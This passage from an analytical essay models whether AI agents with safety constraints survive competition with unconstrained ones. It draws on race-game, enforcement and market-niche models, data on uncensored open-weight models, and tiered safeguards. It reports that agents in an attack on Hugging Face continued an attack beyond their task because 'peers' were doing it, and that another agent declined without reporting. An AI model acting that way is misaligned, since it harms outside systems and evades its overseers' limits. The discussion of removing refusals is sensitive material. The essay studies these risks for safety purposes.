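The larger objection is to the harm the rule permits. People can survive not receiving beer this year, but an agent that stops attacking outside systems only once two thirds of other agents have stopped offers no protection when attacks are most common. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 also makes restraint conditional, but on the company's lead rather than on how many others show restraint. Pragmatic enforcement seems best suited to constraints whose value adds up gradually, and worst suited to those that prevent a single disaster.

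### Slowing down an unsafe rival

Developers can punish each other too, for instance by reporting misconduct or refusing to share research. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds such punishment to its model of a race for a large prize. A punishing team always works safely. After a rival's unsafe round, it slows that rival down but also loses some of its own speed.

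Without punishment, safety spread in this race only when the risk of disaster was above 78%, though the teams jointly preferred safety when the risk was above 33%. The table shows the risk above which safe teams that punish spread when they and their rivals start in equal numbers. These thresholds are calculated from the model for a race long enough that the first round, which has no punishment, hardly matters. Speeds are in steps per round, and the punisher starts at 1 and its rival at 1.5.

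| Punisher slows itself by | Rival slows by | Resulting speeds | Punishers do better when the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 and 1.2 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 1.0 | 71% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | neither advances | 33% |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 and 0.5 | any level |

In the first row, punishing its rival brings the safe team to a stop, and the rival still wins, only a little later. In the third row, punishment also slows both teams equally, but it works much better because a rival that can't finish gains nothing from being faster. This fits Han and colleagues' finding that even inefficient punishment can help if it is strong enough. However, a threat to halt both teams is hard to believe, and in a real race a third team would win.

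The last row shows the opposite problem, with safe teams winning even when there is no risk, because punishment is very effective and takes little from the punisher. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation because, when the risk is below 33%, the teams would earn more if they all moved fast. That threshold would be lower if the calculation included harm to the public.

They also model teams that reward safe partners by speeding them up, for example by lending staff or sharing knowledge. A rewarding team always does worse than a safe team that accepts help and gives none, so rewarders stay rare, but they help safe teams spread. Rewards beat punishments only when they hold the giver back a lot and help the recipient considerably more. Unlike punishments, rewards don't suppress fast development where the risk is low, so Han and colleagues prefer them when the risk is still unknown, and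 prefer penalties when it is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medical products.

### Punishing only broken promises

A team that doesn't know the risk can also let its rivals choose whether to accept the rule. In Han, Lenaerts and colleagues' *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), two teams can promise each other to work safely. If both promise, a team that breaks its word faces punishment from its rival or an outside institution. If one declines, both work unsafely and neither is punished.

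A team that declines therefore no longer gets to race against a slow, safe rival. If we ignore the small deduction for making a promise, two teams that promise earn what two safe teams earned in the short race, and a team that declines earns what two unsafe teams did. Promising is therefore the better choice exactly when the teams would jointly prefer safety, which is when the risk is above 33% if unsafe teams are 50% faster. Han and colleagues report that commitments reduce unsafe development in the disputed range more than punishment alone does, without suppressing it when the risk is low.

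Punishing defectors by dropping safety in return works only if someone catches teams that promise safety and then cut corners. It also adds a second unsafe developer. If each unsafe project has an independent 10% chance of harming the public, one team's retaliation raises the total risk from 10% to 19%. Reciprocity can also sustain unsafe behavior as well as safe behavior. Fernández Domingos and Han found that people in their race game tended to respond to unsafe choices with unsafe choices of their own. In the evolutionary model they fitted to the game, the strategy that did best at the middle level of risk, under strong selection, started with an unsafe move and then copied its rival.

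### Can agents see one another's constraints?

Chassang's results depend on agents knowing what their partners are like before they trade. If enforcers instead misjudge 10% of partners, in either direction, the tipping point at h = 0.5 rises from 67% to 76%. At a 20% error rate it rises to 88%, and at error rates above about 27% enforcers lose ground even when nearly everyone is an enforcer.

Deliberate deception is worse than random error. An agent that displays the norm enforcers' principles but ignores them would trade with everyone and keep all its beer. The simulation hardly tests this, because partners saw the same text that guided the agent's choices. In practice, a company can publish one set of principles and train its model on another. Chassang notes that Anthropic publishes a detailed constitution for Claude, but that checking whether it governs every decision is difficult and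 might expose trade secrets.

He suggests that agents could judge partners by their past behaviour. This works better for frequent behaviour, such as sending beer, than for rare harm. If unconstrained agents each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of damaging a stranger's server on any task, about 37% of them will still have a clean record after 1,000 tasks. A shared record for all copies of a model would distinguish constrained from unconstrained agents much sooner, provided someone collects the incidents and traces each to the right model.

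Even when agents can see misconduct, they may join in. During the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents shared plans on a message board. Chassang quotes one that recognised the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another called it "clearly unethical" and declined. The second agent kept the constraint, but its quoted reasoning includes no attempt to stop the others, which is how a second-order free rider behaves. Chassang proposes training agents to recognise misconduct, preserve the evidence and report it to people or other agents. An agent usually loses less by reporting than by losing a trade, so selection against reporting should be weaker.

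### What exclusion would look like

A real agent that loses a partner can usually find another or do the work itself, so exclusion rarely costs it everything. Let d be the fraction of output that both sides lose when one refuses the other. The beer economy has d = 1. For smaller values, enforcers gain ground when x is above

(c + d − cd) / (d(2 − c)).

| Loss from a refused deal, d | Tipping point at c = 0.06 |
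|---|---|
| 100% | 52% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 20% | 64% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 5% | none: enforcers always lose ground |

Even when everyone takes part, a defector has to lose more from exclusion than it would from following the constraint. Chassang makes the related point that agents have no trade to withhold if a few integrated producers do everything themselves.

Developers could exclude a defector by cutting off its access to models or rented computing. A small company that builds agents on someone else's model could lose its whole product for a few days. But hundreds of models are on sale, so it would probably find a replacement soon, and d might be only a few per cent. Withholding supplies such as advanced chips would hurt far more, because few companies make them.

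Chip suppliers also have less to lose during a shortage, because another customer will buy whatever they withhold. If the enforcer loses nothing by refusing, the tipping point falls to c/d, which is 12% for c = 0.06 and d = 0.5, compared with 55% when both sides lose equally. Enforcement is thus most promising where enforcers can easily replace defectors but are hard to replace themselves.

The third method uses interoperability. For example, most software could refuse connections from uncertified agents. A single refusal might matter little, but a defector refused everywhere would have trouble completing long tasks. The certificate would also make enforcement visible, much as paying into the fund does in Sigmund and colleagues' game.

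All three methods allow second-order free riding. A cloud company that keeps serving an excluded developer gains the business that others turned away, so enforcers would have to exclude that company too. Chassang compares such arrangements to climate clubs, in which countries use access to trade to sustain cooperation on emissions. Governments can set up such a club by treaty, but competing companies that agree to boycott a rival may break competition law.

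The clearest recent example of such a chain in AI worked against a constraint. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic required contractors and suppliers to cut off the company too.

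## Coexistence in separate markets

Refusing to deal with defectors works only if they have nowhere else to sell. A developer that hospitals turn away may find other customers, such as hobbyists who want a chatbot that never refuses. Similarly, constrained agents might lose the hobbyists but survive by serving hospitals.

Most of the calculations so far put both types in one market, where the fitter type eventually replaces the other unless its advantage depends on how common it is. Ecologists call this replacement competitive exclusion. *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* (Hardin, 1960) states it as "Complete competitors cannot coexist" and illustrates it with a bank that has two depositors. The bank pays one 2% interest and the other 2.01%, and takes half of each account whenever their combined savings reach $2 million. The second depositor eventually has all the money, but if the two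 start with equal savings, the first's share takes about 47,000 years to fall to 1%.

Hardin admits that observation can hardly refute the principle, because anyone who finds two competitors coexisting can assume they differ in some unnoticed way. Similarly, the fact that constrained and unconstrained AI agents are both on sale today doesn't show that each has a secure market of its own. At s = 0.01, constrained agents would take more than a century to fall from 90% of a single market to 10%, even with three-month generations.

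### Levene's model

In 1953 the geneticist Howard Levene showed how two types can persist in a divided environment. In his model, copies of both types spread across several markets and compete within each one. Each market then supplies a fixed share of the next generation, regardless of which type did better there. *Long-term adaptive diversity in Levene-type models* (Kisdi, 2001) gives the version for types that reproduce without mating, which suits software.

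With two markets, let z be the first market's share of the total. Let r₁ and r₂ be a rare type's fitness in each market, divided by the common type's fitness there. The rare type spreads if

z r₁ + (1 − z) r₂ > 1.

Both types persist if each of them passes this test when it is rare.

In a hypothetical example, a hospital market and a hobbyist market are the same size. Unconstrained agents are 10% less fit in the hospital market, and constrained agents are 10% less fit in the hobbyist market. A few constrained agents that enter a population of unconstrained ones have a relative fitness of 1/0.9, or about 1.111, in the hospital market and 0.9 in the hobbyist market. Their average relative fitness is about 1.006, so they spread. The same calculation applies to a few unconstrained agents among constrained ones, so neither type can eliminate the other.

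This protection is weak, since a type that starts at 1% of the population needs about 480 generations to reach 10%. It also disappears if one market is even slightly larger than the other. Once hobbyists exceed 52.6% of the total, the average relative fitness of rare constrained agents drops below 1 and they die out. With hobbyists at 60%, that average is 0.984, and constrained agents fall from half the population to a tenth in about 120 generations.

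| Each type's disadvantage in its worse market | Largest share one market can have if both types are to persist |
|---|---|
| 1% | 50.3% |
| 10% | 52.6% |
| 30% | 58.8% |
| 50% | 66.7% |
| 90% | 90.9% |

*Polymorphism in a varied environment* (Maynard Smith and Hoekstra, 1980) examined a family of such models and found that advantages of 10% or less allow coexistence only within a very narrow range of market sizes. Letting the sizes fluctuate between generations did not make coexistence easier. Most estimates of c in earlier sections are below 10%, so in these models separate markets would rarely keep the losing type from disappearing.

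The model assigns copies to markets at random, which makes coexistence look too difficult. Maynard Smith and Hoekstra note that coexistence is easier when individuals seek out the niche that suits them, and AI developers choose their customers. If three quarters of constrained copies go to hospitals and three quarters of unconstrained copies go to hobbyists, both types persist as long as each market has between 23% and 77% of the total. A rare constrained agent then does well mainly because it meets few competitors in hospitals.

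### When one market pays for growth in another

Levene's result also requires each market's contribution to stay fixed. In 1955 Everett Dempster published a similar model in which a market contributes more when the agents in it do well. In that model, the type with the higher average fitness across all markets replaces the other. If hobbyists make up 52% of the total in the example above, unconstrained agents have an average fitness of 0.952 and constrained agents 0.948. With s at about 0.004, constrained agents slowly disappear, although they would survive in Levene's model at the same market sizes.

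Gallet, Froissart and Ravigné (2018) tested the difference with two strains of bacteria, each resistant to a different antibiotic, in *Experimental demonstration of the impact of hard and soft selection regimes*. They grew a mixture of the strains in two tubes, each containing a little of a different one of the antibiotics, then combined cells from both tubes and repeated the process. In some runs they took the same number of cells from each tube, as in Levene's model. In others they took the same volume, so the tube with more growth contributed more cells. The strains coexisted longer when the researchers took equal numbers.

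AI companies fall somewhere between the two models. A developer that earns well from hobbyists can spend the money on chips, salespeople and lower prices for hospitals, as in Dempster's model. But hospitals have a limited amount of work for AI agents, and extra money from hobbyists doesn't create more of it. De Meeûs and Goudet analysed such mixtures in *Adaptive diversity in heterogeneous environments* (2000) and found that two specialists with equal and opposite strengths are very unlikely to coexist, and that their chances are best when the two resources are equally plentiful.

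But equal markets also favour a compromise. When constrained and unconstrained agents each have half of both markets in the first example, average fitness in each market is 0.95. An agent with a moderate constraint and a fitness of 0.96 in both markets would therefore spread and take share from both specialists, while one with 0.94 would fail. Kisdi shows that specialists can last only if a compromise lowers fitness enough in both markets. For example, a partial record of an agent's actions may satisfy neither hospitals that insist on a complete record nor hobbyists who refuse any record.

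### The segments on sale today

No one has measured s separately for each part of the AI market, so the table relies partly on reasoning and on evidence from earlier sections.

| Segment | What its buyers seem to favour | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals, banks and other regulated business | Constraints that protect their records and keep agents within scope | Mostly reasoning |
| Defence | Fewer limits on lawful use | The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic |
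| Security research | Fewer refusals | Anthropic offers a looser version to approved customers |
| Companion and adult products | Flattery, sexual content, few refusals | User experiments, products on sale |
| Open models advertised as uncensored | No refusals | Counts of models and applications |

Buyers in a market segment can favour one constraint and reject another. A security company might want an agent that writes attack code when asked but never attacks a system outside its assignment. "Constrained" and "unconstrained" therefore describe different products in different segments.

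The last segment, open-weight models whose refusals someone has deliberately removed, is the best documented. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 such models on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies that can run on home computers. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one common method, up from about 600 in 2024.

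These are still few compared with the more than 2 million public models the site hosted in 2025. Counts of models are also a poor measure of use. According to Hugging Face (2026), about half of its models have fewer than 200 downloads, while the 200 most popular account for nearly half of all downloads. Orr (2026), in *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb*, puts downloads of altered models in the millions, but his company sells AI security. Nobody can count how often people run these models, because a model on a home computer sends no records to its developer.

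Applications built on these models are a better sign of demand. 10a Labs found 1,643 of them on the code-sharing site GitHub. Developers created about 30 a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The growth began in mid-2025, months before a new tool made removing refusals much easier. It coincided with improvements in the software people use to install models at home. Demand seems to depend more on how easily people can run these models than on how many exist. Most of the projects are probably tiny, since they average seven stars (user bookmarks) each, or about 11,600 in total.

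A few companies sell to this segment too. Venice.ai offers 144 models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and several it advertises as uncensored. It commissioned one of the uncensored models from an independent developer. Its basic uncensored model costs $0.20 per million input tokens, while Claude Fable 5.1 costs $10, or 50 times as much, according to tbreak. Most of that gap presumably reflects capability, so we can infer little from it about what buyers would pay to avoid refusals.

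### Permissive models and their capabilities

Some developers train their own permissive models instead of releasing altered copies. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models that Nous Research trained to be "neutrally-aligned". The researchers wrote 166 prompts in 32 categories that leading models tend to refuse, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each answer was a refusal. A higher score means fewer refusals, except in three categories, including suicide and human trafficking, where refusing earns points.

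| Model, August 2025 | Score |
|---|---|
| Hermes 4, with reasoning | 57.1 |
| Grok 4 | 51.3 |
| Hermes 4, without reasoning | 43.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5 | 11.3 |

These models are more than a year old, and the company that made Hermes also wrote the test. But Grok 4, a leading commercial model, scored close to Hermes, so permissiveness wasn't confined to hobbyists.

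The open model DeepSeek R1 refused more often than Hermes, scoring only 16.7 on the refusal test, but did better in science and mathematics. R1 scored 78.1% on the GPQA science test and 86.5% on the AIME24 mathematics test, while the largest version of Hermes scored 70.6% and 81.9%. Differences in engineering can easily outweigh any gain from dropping refusals, so a customer who rarely meets a refusal would have had reason to choose R1.

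Uncensored copies have an advantage that Levene's model leaves out. Their makers don't pay to train a model from scratch, because Meta, Google, Alibaba and others have already done so. When one of these companies releases a more capable constrained model, the makers of uncensored copies can start from it. The uncensored segment could therefore survive on almost no revenue, as long as companies keep publishing capable weights. Removing one model from a website has little effect, because other people have repackaged each original an average of 2.4 times under separate accounts.

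### One model with two sets of safeguards

A developer can also serve both kinds of market with one lineage. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). TechSpot reported that anyone can buy Fable, which blocks some high-risk work in cybersecurity and scientific research. Anthropic offers the more permissive Mythos to certain US organisations for approved cybersecurity and life-science work.

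The two Claude products share weights, so income from either can pay for the next version of both. If security companies prefer looser safeguards, Anthropic can run more copies of Mythos without losing market share to an unconstrained rival. Their preference changes how many copies run under each set of safeguards but need not favour one lineage over another. For example, if Mythos accounted for 5% of copies and grew 20% faster than Fable each generation, about half of all copies would have the looser safeguards after 16 generations, although no constrained lineage had died out.

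In Levene's terms, such a lineage is close to the best type in both markets, so it can outcompete a developer that applies one policy to everyone. Its alignment tax is also lower. In an earlier example, s was 0.075 for an assistant that wrongly refuses many security requests, and approved customers would no longer face most of those refusals. Ordinary customers may lose little as well. Tom's Guide's *Claude Fable 5 is here* says that the previous version passed flagged requests to a weaker model, and that Anthropic reported no such switch in at least 95% of sessions. If a switch removes a fifth of a session's value, the average loss is at most 1%, though a small security firm without approval could lose much more.

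Outsiders remain protected only if the developer approves the right customers. Strict vetting leaves out honest researchers who work alone or outside the United States, which gives them a reason to use an uncensored open model instead. Loose vetting lets in people who will misuse the system or fail to protect their accounts.

Separate safeguards are also easier to drop. In the earlier example of two constraints in one training run, protection for strangers lasted because removing it would have damaged protection that customers wanted. A developer can switch off a separate safeguard for selected accounts without causing that damage. Approving one more customer changes little, so a developer could loosen its policy substantially without deciding to abandon it.

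### Countries as markets

Countries can act as separate markets when their laws differ. The result depends on whether a law applies to developers based in the country or to anyone who sells there.

Suppose a country requires a constraint that lowers fitness by 6%, and the rule covers only developers based there. A developer that moves abroad loses 30% of its computing power once but avoids the 6% loss in every later generation. It is better off after about six generations, which take between eighteen months and six years. Developers that expect to compete for longer than that have a reason to leave, and they can still sell to their old customers.

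A rule based on where a model is sold removes this option. The EU's AI Act applies to models on the European market wherever their developers are based. If Europe accounts for 20% of a company's sales, withdrawing would cost it 20% of sales and the constraint only 6%, so the company complies. If it can sell only one version, it keeps the constraint everywhere, and Europe's rule also protects people in other countries. A market has this effect whenever its share of the company's sales is larger than the constraint's cost.

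Selling two versions weakens the effect. A constraint that applies only in Europe costs the company 6% of the fifth of its sales made there, or 1.2% of total sales. The company will keep the constraint worldwide only if maintaining a second version would cost more than the other 4.8% of total sales. Judging by Fable and Mythos, a second version can be cheap when only the safeguards differ. A habit that a model acquires throughout pretraining would be harder to vary by country, so European rules requiring such a habit might spread further.

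A market can split by language even under a single law, because refusal training reduces helpfulness more in some languages than in others. Yoon and colleagues found that the gap with English was generally larger for languages with less available training text.

Rules based on the buyer's location work best for constraints that protect the buyer. A hospital in Paris, for example, gets the protection that European law requires for its files. But an agent sold legally to someone outside Europe can still attack a server in Paris. To deter that, the law would have to hold sellers liable for damage wherever it occurs, and a French court may struggle to collect from a company with no property in Europe.

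Open models are harder still, because anyone can download them without a local seller. They also come from different countries. In the 10a Labs data, the share of uncensored releases based on Chinese models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed between 43% and 51%. If the United States stopped its companies from publishing weights, makers of uncensored models could keep using Chinese ones.

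### Whether coexistence is enough

Even if constrained agents keep most of the market and unconstrained ones survive in a small niche, that niche could cause most of the harm to outsiders. The table shows the niche's share of that harm for different niche sizes and rates of harm per agent.

| Unconstrained share of agents | 10 times as harmful | 100 times as harmful | 1,000 times as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
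| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 2% | 17% | 67% | 95% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% | 99% |

Nobody knows which column is right, but misuse is probably concentrated in the niche, because people who want help with a crime have the most reason to avoid refusals. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) notes that cybercriminals increasingly build malicious services on uncensored models. 10a Labs classified 25% of the applications it found as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. Some uses are plainly legitimate. One researcher told Michigan Public that police might use such a model to simulate a terrorist attack.

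Shrinking the niche still helps when harm accumulates gradually. If unconstrained agents are 100 times as harmful, reducing them from 10% of the population to 2% cuts total harm by 73%. It helps much less against a disaster that a single copy could cause. According to the International AI Safety Report, as cited by Michigan Public, open models are less than a year behind the most capable closed ones. Against such a disaster, keeping refusals on the leading models may therefore give defenders less than a year before an uncensored model has similar abilities. Defenders can use that time to repair vulnerable software, but it is hard to see what would give them a similar head start against a biological weapon.

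A niche can also supply unconstrained agents to other markets. The model Venice.ai commissioned led to 73 repackaged versions, and 77 projects on GitHub use either that model or the company's paid service. At least one of these projects copies a known criminal chatbot. This supply can keep unconstrained agents common even in markets where selection is against them. Suppose constrained agents have a 5% advantage in the main market, but in every generation unconstrained agents from the niche replace 1% of the agents there. The unconstrained share of the main market then settles at 20%, which is the inflow divided by the advantage. If the advantage falls to 1%, equal to the inflow, constrained agents eventually disappear from the main market too.

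The same process can help constrained agents. If they lose the general market but keep hospitals and banks as customers, their developers continue to train them, test them and fix their faults. A government that later decided to require the constraint elsewhere could point to products already in use, and developers would not have to rebuild the techniques from old papers.
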